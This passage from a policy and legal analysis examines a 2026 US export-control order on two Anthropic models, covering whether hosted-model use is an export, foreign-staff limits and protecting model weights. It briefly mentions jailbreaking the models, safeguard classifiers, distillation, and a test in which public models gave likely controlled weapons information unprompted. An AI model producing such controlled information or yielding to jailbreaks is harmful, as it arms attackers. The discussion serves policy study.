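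Krikorian has good evidence that defenders use these models. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single Firefox release. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in 281 open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97 of them, or about 6%. He concludes that there is a shortage of people to sort and fix bugs. He is probably right, but that also means a short break from finding new bugs did limited harm, since maintainers still had about 1,500 to work through and some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview throughout the order.

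Attackers probably lost even less. The order took something useful only from attackers who had a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and nobody had reported one by 30 June. Defenders were certain to lose a modest amount, while the order's benefit depended on someone finding a much better jailbreak during those 18 days.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Krikorian accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who also oppose the order, concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Another reason for officials to start with Anthropic was that its models were probably the best at hacking.

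AISI's results only weakly support giving priority to restricting the most capable model. The best evidence for doing so in June was that the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, but the order apparently didn't restrict Mythos Preview. Such a policy also must change when another model becomes the most capable, and a control that names two models can't do that unless Commerce issues another order.

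Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that denying access works at all. They argue that the gap with China narrowed during three years of chip controls, and they describe GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the day after the order, as part of the market's reply. AISI's figures also show the gap narrowing, at least in cyber, but they don't show how wide it would have been without the chip controls. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order could have affected when Z.ai released the model and how it advertised it, but not what the model could do.

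A delay is most valuable if defenders use it. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", the period when defenders have the most capable closed models and attackers don't yet have an equivalent without safeguards. For Mythos 5, this period ran from 9 June to some time in November. The order was in force for 18 days, roughly a tenth of that period. For the first 14 of those 18 days, defenders couldn't use Mythos 5 either.

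The time matters because fixing software is slow, and the fixes can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches every user, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who don't have the update yet. In October, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could do this. *Open-weight models* reports that it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A few extra months would let Mozilla find more bugs, but it would also need to get its updates to users faster.

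By this reasoning, the exemption of 26 June was a better policy than the original order. It let the listed American organisations look for flaws in their own systems again while keeping Mythos 5 from the public. It did not help defenders abroad, who would face the same attackers once Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public.

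## Does US law treat using a hosted model as an export?

US law probably doesn't treat using a hosted model as an export, although no court has ruled on it. BIS has said for years that letting foreigners use software on an American server isn't an export if they don't receive its source code or the technology behind it. In June 2026 Commerce issued an order that treated the use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as an export, but withdrew it before a judge could decide whether the law allowed this.

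Whether using a hosted model counts as an export determines how much an order naming that model can restrict. Rozenshtein says Commerce might be controlling the weights, the dangerous information a model can produce, or any access to the running model.

| What the order controls | Whom it restricts | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | People who can get at the file, mostly some of the developer's own staff | Small, since handing over weights probably does release technology |
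| Certain answers | Foreign users who obtain controlled information | Commerce has to show which answers are controlled |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS hasn't traditionally counted use as an export |

### What the EAR count as an export

Two parts of the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* could apply to a chatbot. One covers "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", including sending or taking an item out "in any manner". The other covers deemed exports of technology and source code "but not object code".

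Suppose two Canadian programmers use Fable 5. One works in Toronto and the other in Chicago, on a work visa.

To treat the Toronto programmer's use of Fable 5 as an export, Commerce has to identify an item that left the country. The weights stay on the server, so only an answer crosses the border. Under BIS's *Part 734*, information that doesn't meet the definition of "technology" is, with one minor exception, not subject to the EAR. A summary of a rental contract clearly doesn't meet it. If Fable 5 writes a program for him, that program is software and could be an item, but the export would then be the program, not Fable 5.

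Commerce can treat the Chicago programmer's use of the model as an export only if there is a release, which under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* means that she learns controlled technology or source code. In a 2016 rule that Harvard Law Review quotes, BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology isn't one because it doesn't reveal anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees even less than a visitor who walks past a controlled machine, since she never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

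The exclusion of object code makes Commerce's position harder still. If an American company gives the Chicago programmer a compiled copy of a controlled program, she has the whole program on her laptop, and this still isn't a deemed export. It would be strange if typing questions into a program on someone else's server counted when receiving a copy doesn't. (The exclusion doesn't help in Toronto, because emailing him the compiled program would be an ordinary export. But a Fable 5 user doesn't receive a copy of anything.)

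The EAR treat handing over a password as a release only if using the password releases the technology itself. Commerce could argue that the API keys customers use to reach Fable 5 are similar to passwords, but an API key lets a customer question the model without letting her read its weights.

BIS has also addressed cloud services directly, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that all three are still on the bureau's website and that companies have relied on them widely. According to the firm, BIS has consistently taken the view that remote access to cloud software is neither an export nor a deemed export, as long as the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service, whereas the EAR control items.

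These opinions don't bind BIS forever. *Part 734* warns companies not to treat an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". An agency can also change its position on a new kind of product, and the software of 2014 couldn't find security holes by itself. But a company that has followed published advice for a decade can reasonably expect BIS to publish any change to it. BIS instead made the change in June, in a confidential letter to one company.

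### Did the letter restrict hosted access at all?

According to Harvard Law Review, the letter restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign person. These are standard terms in the EAR. If the letter used them in their usual sense, it applied to the weights and didn't restrict chatbot users, as Phillips-Robins, the former Commerce adviser, suspected. Anthropic would then have shut out its customers unnecessarily.

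Commerce's second letter makes this reading hard to accept. It exempted more than a hundred organisations, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. There is no sign that Anthropic planned to give these organisations the weights, so the exemption would have had almost no effect unless Commerce thought hosted access needed a licence. The exemption, as Reddie points out, also expressly included "deemed exports and reexports".

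Lutnick used the same terms when he ended the order. In the statement Fox Business quotes, he said Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". He withdrew the requirement without conceding that Commerce lacked the power to impose it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes that power as control over the "mere usage" of a model.

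### Can distillation turn use into a release?

Commerce's best argument for counting use as a release is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to get much of what it would have gained by stealing the weights. Commerce could say that if the deemed-export rule is meant to stop foreigners from acquiring a technology, it shouldn't matter how they acquire it.

But the test under the EAR is whether a foreign person has received the technology, and distillation shows only that she might be able to build something similar with much more work. That possibility is close to the "potential access" that BIS said in 2016 was not a release.

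The argument also doesn't apply to most users. Distillation takes a very large number of prompts, and the Chicago programmer who asks Fable 5 to fix a few bugs each day doesn't acquire any meaningful part of its abilities. At most, the risk would justify requiring a licence for bulk querying, or for accounts that appear to belong to a rival laboratory. Even a successful distiller doesn't learn Fable 5's weights or how Anthropic trained it.

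### Are some of a model's answers controlled technology?

Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make, which doesn't depend on the model being released. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable 5 explained how to build a cyberattack tool that the EAR already control, the explanation might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to whoever asked.

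Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that whether information is controlled depends on its content, not on who or what wrote it, so a missile schematic is controlled in a chat window just as it is in a stolen blueprint. The article also argues that the exporter is the company that runs the model, because the company decides who gets access and which safeguards apply, while the user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so a company couldn't avoid it just by showing that the user had jailbroken the model.

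The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article describes, tested whether this could happen in practice. It asked publicly available models from four American developers for information about several categories of weapons and military equipment, and worked with an expert in classifying such information. Without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test doesn't show that they were correct.

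The test also helps Commerce less than it appears to, because the institute was testing for information controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on weapons. Items that only the State Department controls are outside the EAR, so a model's explanation of a missile part may violate a rule that Commerce doesn't administer.

The main problem with this argument is that Lutnick didn't make it. His letter required a licence for two models but, according to Mayer Brown, didn't identify any item they were needed to develop, produce or use. Almost all requests to Fable 5 have nothing to do with controlled technology, and an answer can't have been released before the model writes it. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.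 Whether the filters could do so is a factual question, and Anthropic had quite good evidence on its side.

If the argument succeeded, the model's name would not matter. An explanation of how to build a controlled tool would need a licence whether Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.5 produced it, and would have needed one before Commerce sent any letter. Developers could already be liable for unlicensed answers. But it would be very hard to check which answers need a licence, because the same answer may need none for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. The model can't reliably identify a user's nationality or location.

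### A military-intelligence rule applied to everyone

Even if using Fable 5 is an export, Commerce still needed the power to require a licence for its use by any foreign person in the world. Lutnick's first choice, section 744.22, is odd because BIS created its controls, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (January 2021), to deal with "certain military-intelligence end uses" and the people behind them, and the section names the countries it targets.

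The application procedure shows how badly this licence requirement fits an ordinary customer. Under BIS's text of the section, an applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user of the item. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a dentist in Lisbon, it would have had nothing to report, and BIS would still have started from its presumption of denial.

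The government would answer that access could be diverted to foreign intelligence services. Anyone can open an account, and an intelligence service can do so through a front company in Lisbon as easily as through one in Shanghai. Since Anthropic couldn't tell front companies from ordinary customers, the risk came from foreign users as a whole. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

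This argument has some merit, but it would also apply to ordinary goods such as laptops, which a spy agency can buy in Lisbon. If the possibility of a disguised buyer is enough, BIS could use section 744.22 to require a worldwide licence for almost any useful American product, and the list of countries would limit very little. BIS has usually aimed its letters at particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as a fairly regular way to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties, and identifies only the breadth of this one as new.

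The section lets BIS require a licence for particular exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but it doesn't let BIS decide by letter that another activity counts as an export.

### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick's other authority, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, is a better basis for a worldwide rule because it isn't limited to a list of countries or to military intelligence. Its examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required, so a letter is an acceptable way to impose one.

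The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether Commerce had followed the "interagency and public notice process" that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging. If it hadn't, they wanted to know what authority it had to skip the process. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked for the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk and the test reports that supported it. They asked whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control to other developers.

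An interim control is supposed to be temporary, applying while Commerce goes through the process of identifying an emerging technology, and there is no report that Commerce ever began that process for Mythos 5 or models like it. Commerce could reply that a control that has to wait for public comment is no use in an emergency, and that this is why Congress allowed interim ones. That is a fair reason to act before the public has commented, but without the identification process, the Secretary could restrict any new product for as long as he liked by calling it emerging.

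Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to a public answer at the July hearing, when he said that letters don't necessarily go through "the same kind of interagency process" as licences. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said a letter doesn't need their formal approval, according to S&P Global.

Kessler is probably right about whether letters in general need other departments' approval, but his reported answers don't address what the House members asked. The members had asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology, which Lutnick needed only because he had also relied on section 4817.

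At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies, when it should be writing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

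### Published software and free speech

Harvard Law Review calls the EAR's exception for published software a "plausible out" for Anthropic, because the public had been using Fable 5 for three days when the letter arrived.

The exception seems a poor fit for a hosted model. Under the EAR, something is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Anyone could use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could download it or pass it on. The exception fits a model with downloadable weights much better. Awkwardly, this means a developer that releases its weights to everyone may escape the EAR entirely, while one that keeps them on its own servers behind safeguards remains subject to the regulations.

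Whether an individual answer counts as published is harder to decide. Information in a public textbook is still published when Fable 5 repeats it. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has written down before, and it sends them only to one user. The Just Security article on outputs concludes that such an answer isn't published merely because anyone could have asked for it.

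The free-speech argument has a similar gap. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. IEEPA can clearly reach services, since Treasury sanctions under it include a ban on providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. But Lutnick relied on the 2018 export-control Act, which has no Berman Amendment but requires an export. What counts as an export therefore mattered more than free speech.

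A court might still have considered the First Amendment directly. The EAR already make some allowance for it. A printed book containing encryption source code isn't subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is. That distinction wouldn't have helped Anthropic, whose product exists only in electronic form.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the order. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic didn't join the case and, when asked about it, repeated an earlier statement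 thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (the general law on how agencies make decisions), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It asked the court to strike down the order and to suspend it in the meantime with a preliminary injunction.

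Legion's first argument was its best. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the parts on judicial review, so a complaint about poor reasoning or missing notice might have failed before a court considered its merits. Lutnick hadn't cited IEEPA, so Legion's claim about informational materials would have needed a judge to apply IEEPA's limits to a different law. But a court can generally still ask whether an official has done something the statute doesn't authorise, and requiring a licence for a transaction that isn't an export would be a good example.

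Legion's developers were in Canada, so the court would have had to decide whether sending an answer abroad counts as exporting the model. It might not have needed to consider the deemed-export rule, where BIS's explanations of "release" are most useful to a challenger.

The court never reached that question because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's law firm announced this on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit set no precedent, so another company that receives such a letter will have to litigate from the beginning.

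This may happen again. A company under an order like June's wants its product back quickly. Negotiating with Commerce over the June order took 18 days, while a lawsuit could take much longer and would annoy the officials who decide whether to lift the order. Customers have less to lose by suing, but their case becomes moot once the order is lifted.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS the power that Commerce later claimed it already had. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the exports, reexports and in-country transfers covered by the 2018 Act. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to reach a controlled item from a different physical location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could seriously threaten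 national security or foreign policy. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby, a site that tracks bills.

The bill's supporters were thinking mainly about chips. A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced American chip can still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. Representative Bill Huizenga objected to this in the Congressional Record (2026), saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

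The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, justified it by telling the House that under existing laws and regulations, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Critics of the June order have relied on this argument. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power the bureau already had.

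The inference is sensible but not conclusive. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more carefully that current law doesn't "explicitly" cover remote access, and Congress sometimes passes a bill to clarify the law rather than change it. Amo also said that the Biden administration had taken steps against remote use of American chips in its AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued without any such bill. Courts usually give little weight to what one chamber in 2026 thought about a law that both chambers passed in 2018. BIS's advisory opinions are better evidence, because they show how the agency that administers the rules understood them.

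If the bill had been law in June, Commerce would have had a much easier case. Both Canadian programmers would have been reaching a remote model over a network, so nobody would have had to argue about whether an answer reveals technology. One supporter, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text that passed covers any foreign person. So the bill would support a worldwide order like Lutnick's, if he made the required finding about risk and the model counted as an item under the Act.

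Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in the Senate in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that the House bill went to the same committee and was still there in August 2026. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

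## How does restricting foreign staff differ from restricting the weights?

A restriction on foreign staff limits who may use a model, while a restriction on the weights limits where the weights may go. A staff restriction can keep a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from using a model she helped to build, but it doesn't stop an American colleague from copying the weights. Restricting the weights can make it harder for either of them to copy the file, but a foreign customer can still ask the model for help with a cyberattack.

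The June order covered both sending the models abroad and giving foreign persons access to them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted the weights but not the use of a hosted model. The rule is the most detailed American attempt to control model weights, though BIS never enforced it.

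### Keeping foreign staff away from a model

A company that has to restrict foreign staff starts with its personnel records. American employers already check that each new employee may work in the country, but an engineer on a work visa and one with a green card both pass that check, and only the first is a foreign person. The company therefore has to establish immigration status separately, and then find out which country each foreign person counts as belonging to.

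Only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Under an ordinary control, that can decide whether the company needs a licence to share technology with her. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) explains that a company needs a licence only if it would also need one to send the same technology to the employee's home country. The company could therefore show her, without a licence, a chip design that needs one for Iran but not for Canada.

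The June order applied to every country, so Anthropic needed a licence for a Canadian engineer just as it did for a Chinese or Russian one. The engineer's citizenship could still have affected whether BIS granted the licence.

Checking status carries its own legal risk, because American law also protects green-card holders and refugees from discrimination in hiring. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over its export-compliance checks, which had required green-card holders to show foreign passports.

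Once the company knows who its foreign staff are, it has to change its systems. It can easily block an engineer's login to Mythos 5, but an AI developer builds its own models into many of its tools. Suppose one tool sends every proposed code change to Mythos 5 for review. The Canadian engineer would receive Mythos 5's comments on her code without ever opening the model. The company then has to run a second version of the tool on an older model for foreign staff, or remove Mythos 5 from the tool for everyone.

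Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns customers about this kind of indirect use. Some software automatically switches to a developer's newest model, so a company might give foreign staff a restricted model without anyone deciding to. The firm advises companies to identify which employees and contractors can access a model, and to record when they cut off access and what they used instead.

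Anthropic could apply the deemed-export rule to its employees, because it knows who they are and controls their accounts. Chip companies have separated staff this way for decades. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, therefore goes too far when it writes that the rule made compliance "completely impossible" because Anthropic couldn't use location to block a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office. The rule also doesn't cover every foreign-born engineer, since many are citizens. R Street is right about customers, who can open an account with an email address and hide their location with a virtual private network.

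### Waiting for a licence

If the company wants a foreign engineer to keep using the model, it can apply for a licence for her. BIS considers whether she is suitable to receive the technology and may attach security conditions to its approval.

BIS hasn't always checked that companies follow those conditions. The GAO recommended in 2002 that Commerce set up a programme to monitor compliance, and found in 2011 that Commerce still had none. A BIS official later told Commerce's inspector general that BIS had carried out the 2002 recommendations, but the inspector general didn't verify this.

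The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS presents that average as a good result because it beat the 90-day statutory benchmark despite a 43-day government shutdown. A July letter to the bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), calls it a "stark increase" from 38 days in 2023.

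A company may not learn much about its own wait from an average over all applications. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a think tank survey of technology exporters, found much longer waits than the official average of 38 days, though its sample leaned towards semiconductor exports. BIS may refer an application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee and sometimes to a second one. The review clock can also stop while the applicant answers questions.

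Separate figures for deemed exports are harder to find. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* counts 1,016 deemed-export cases that year and 1,026 the year before. These numbers are too old to predict today's volume, but at the 2002 rate, a single AI developer applying separately for each of 500 foreign employees would have added about half a year's worth of cases.

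If Anthropic had applied for the Canadian engineer's licence on Monday 15 June 2026 and BIS had taken the average 62 days, the answer would have come on 16 August. By then Lutnick had withdrawn the order, and Anthropic had been using the more capable Model 2 for at least a month. BIS might also have refused the licence, given the presumption of denial.

### Guarding the weights

Protecting weights is simpler in some ways than restricting a workforce, because weights are a file. A company can keep fewer copies, give fewer people access to them and limit how fast data can leave the servers.

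*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scheme for measuring this protection. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A company at level 1 can hold off amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target.

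Security level 5, the top level, is still largely a goal. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it, which suggests that American developers have not yet done so.

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some researchers still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expects developers to move them into data centres. Laptops are a poor place for export-controlled weights because their owners can carry them abroad.

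Anthropic described stricter measures in May 2025. It required two people to authorise access to its weights and began to limit how much data could leave the systems that held them. But the security standard it was applying didn't cover sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who already had access and knew how to avoid detection.

Limiting the flow of data protects the weights because they are large. The 2025 rule used the same idea in its security conditions. The operator had to set and enforce a maximum output rate for every interface that could reach the weights. If someone could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as a service that only accepts prompts and returns answers.

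Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the critical rate is:

2 × 10¹² ÷ 15.8 million ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

This limit is below the speed of most home internet connections, but it still allows about 20,000 English words to be sent every second. A researcher can do a lot of ordinary work within it, while someone copying the whole file would need more than six months and would have to go unnoticed throughout.

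The rule's other conditions were more conventional. The weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. An outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year, and the server rooms could not have windows.

The rule also limited where the weights could go. It listed the United States and 18 partners, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in any of these places could receive controlled weights without an individual licence if it met the security conditions. It could store them in most of the world, but not in Macau or 22 countries including China, Russia and Iran, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). An American company could therefore have kept the weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but if it had applied for a licence to give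 them to a Brazilian company, BIS would have started from a presumption of denial.

These conditions came with permission to store weights abroad. The licence requirement barely covered weights that stayed in the United States, where theft and careless employees are equally serious risks. An export rule can forbid a company to send weights to an insecure site, but the company's security at home depends mostly on its own choices or on other laws.

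### Five ways a model's abilities can reach someone abroad

The table treats an export rule on the weights and a security standard separately, because a company can have either without the other.

| Route | Bar on use by foreign persons | Export rule on the weights | Security standard for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer queries the model | Stops it, if use counts as an export | No effect | No effect |
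| Foreign employee uses the model | Stops it without a licence | Applies only if she can get at the file | Little effect on ordinary use |
| Insider copies the weights | Removes some possible insiders | Forbids taking the copy abroad or giving it to a foreign person | Makes copying harder for everyone |
| Outsider steals the weights | No effect | Little practical effect on the thief | Main defence |
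| US person passes on the model's answers | Almost no effect | No effect | No effect |

The first route is the one that worried officials in June, when they feared that a foreign user would jailbreak Fable 5. Only a restriction on use can stop a foreign customer from querying the model, and the legal basis for such a restriction is weak. The 2025 rule deliberately left this route open because the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted people abroad to keep using even the most advanced American models through applications and programming interfaces. Its officials wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on that access.

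The risk of insider theft depends more on how many people can copy the weights than on how many can use the model. Suppose ten employees can each copy the weights alone, and four of them are foreign persons. If the company bars those four, a foreign intelligence service could still bribe or threaten any of the other six. If the company instead requires two people to approve every copy, the service has to recruit two of the ten or find a way around the system, and all ten can keep working.

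A developer that complies with a bar on foreign staff can still have its weights stolen by a hacker in Moscow. An export rule on the weights wouldn't directly stop the hacker either, because it only adds another offence to the ones the hacker is already committing. But it may help indirectly by keeping copies out of data centres that are easier to break into.

Neither control does much to stop an American from forwarding a model's answers. R Street points out that the June order didn't prevent a US person from querying the model and sending the results to a foreign national. However, if an answer itself contains controlled technology, the American who emails it abroad may need an export licence.

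This gap could become large if someone built a business on it. An American could open an account and relay prompts from hundreds of users abroad. Anthropic might notice the unusual volume and close the account, but it would have to rely on its own monitoring, as it already does against distillation.

### What insiders have taken

Insiders have stolen secrets from companies that develop AI. In the best-documented case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked as a software engineer at Google, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he took thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China.

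Prosecutors said Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method doesn't work for weights, which are far too large to paste into a note. A limit on outgoing data that would stop someone from copying a 2-terabyte model might not block a few thousand pages of text.

It's unclear whether a bar on foreign persons would have applied to Ding. Prosecutors described his nationality, but that doesn't settle the question, because a Chinese national with a green card is a US person under the EAR. Even if he counted as a foreign person, neither a restriction on using a named model nor a rule on weights would have covered documents about chips and data-centre software.

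Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer with US citizenship, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project before he left to start a company that Uber bought. Donald Trump pardoned him the following year. The beneficiary was an American rival, so this wasn't an export case, but it shows that American companies have to protect their secrets from US citizens too.

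Weights themselves have also leaked. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The employee could share the file because the customer had received a copy. A rule on who may hold the weights would address this, as would keeping the model on Mistral's servers, but a ban on foreign staff at Mistral would not.

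Three cases can't show whether foreign staff are more likely to steal than citizens are. A reasonable argument for still considering foreign ties is that a government can put pressure on an employee whose parents live under its control, and may find it easier to offer her a career at home. But citizenship is only a rough measure of those ties. A rule based on it would restrict a Canadian with no connection to any hostile state, but not an American who used to work for a Chinese state laboratory.

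The 2025 rule handled this better in its conditions for data centres abroad. Operators had to vet people who could enter a data centre unescorted. They were supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a country in the restricted group, and look more closely at people who had worked for companies based there. The same employment checks applied to Americans and foreign persons.

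### What the restriction on staff costs

Foreign-born researchers do a large share of American AI research. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated in 2023 that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had earned it in the United States. This isn't the share of foreign persons, because some of those researchers had since become citizens or permanent residents, and the figure covers universities as well as companies. But a rule that excludes foreign persons clearly affects a large group.

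Three days after the order, Rozenshtein argued that restricting foreign staff could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Rozenshtein also wrote that, in the longer run, the restriction would make it very difficult for American developers to secure foreign talent. That effect depends on how long such a rule lasts. Few people would turn down a job over an 18-day interruption, but more might if Commerce could cut off their access to their own work at any time.

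The first point fits the June order well. Anthropic had to train a better classifier for Fable 5 before Lutnick would lift the control, and testing a classifier means trying to jailbreak the model behind it. Read literally, the order barred the company's foreign safeguards researchers from doing that without a licence. No public figure shows how many of the safeguards researchers are foreign persons, so we can't tell how much the bar slowed the work. Any delay was limited, because Anthropic finished within 18 days.

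Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 after 14 days. The exemption, as Axios quotes it, covered all the company's "foreign national employees", without distinguishing between countries such as Canada and China. This is quite good evidence that the government thought the restriction on staff did little for security. If officials had been worried about particular nationalities, they could have exempted only employees from friendly countries. They may also have wanted those employees to help with the safeguards, but that would equally suggest that they considered losing this help worse than the risk of giving the employees access.

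### How the 2025 rule treated foreign employees

The 2025 rule exempted most foreign employees of American companies. A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but the requirement didn't apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in one of the 19 listed places, including the United States. Under the EAR, the term generally covers people employed for at least a year and long-term contractors who work full-time under the company's direction. A summer intern or a visiting researcher might not have qualified.

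The exemption depended on where the employer was based, not on the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at Anthropic could therefore have handled the weights in San Francisco without a licence, which is almost the reverse of the June order. The exemption appears not to have covered Iranians, Syrians and North Koreans, since BIS also controlled the weights under separate anti-terrorism rules that the exemption didn't mention.

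BIS gives no reason where it sets out this exemption in the Federal Register, but it had explained a similar decision about chips. In October 2022 it required licences to send advanced chip technology to China, but let American companies share that technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that officials said the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of leaks, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments agreed.

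BIS later asked the public about the chip exemption and decided to keep it. Most commenters supported the exemption, warning that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment and force companies to remove experienced employees. They were probably describing a real problem, though companies also have an interest in avoiding licences.

The inspector general objected to BIS's lack of a plan for reducing the remaining risk, not to the exemption itself. BIS relied partly on companies to limit which employees could see the technology, reasoning that a leak would hurt the companies too. But it had no programme to check whether those limits worked. In August 2024, BIS agreed to take further steps and planned more outreach to companies.

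That criticism also applies to AI weights. If the government lets foreign employees handle the weights because companies have good internal controls, it should have some way of knowing that the controls are good. The 2025 rule required an annual outside assessment of approved data centres abroad, but it attached no such condition to the exemption for employees in the United States, so a company could have relied on the exemption while its researchers kept weights on their laptops.

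| | June 2026 order | January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer queries the model in San Francisco | Licence needed until the exemption of 26 June, which covered only Mythos 5 | No licence needed |
| The same engineer opens the weights file at work | Licence needed until the same exemption | No licence needed if she is a permanent employee |
| She takes the weights to Toronto on a laptop | Licence needed | Licence needed, because a laptop wouldn't meet the security conditions |
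| American colleague takes the weights to Toronto on a laptop | Licence needed | Licence needed, for the same reason |

### Who may work on the next model?

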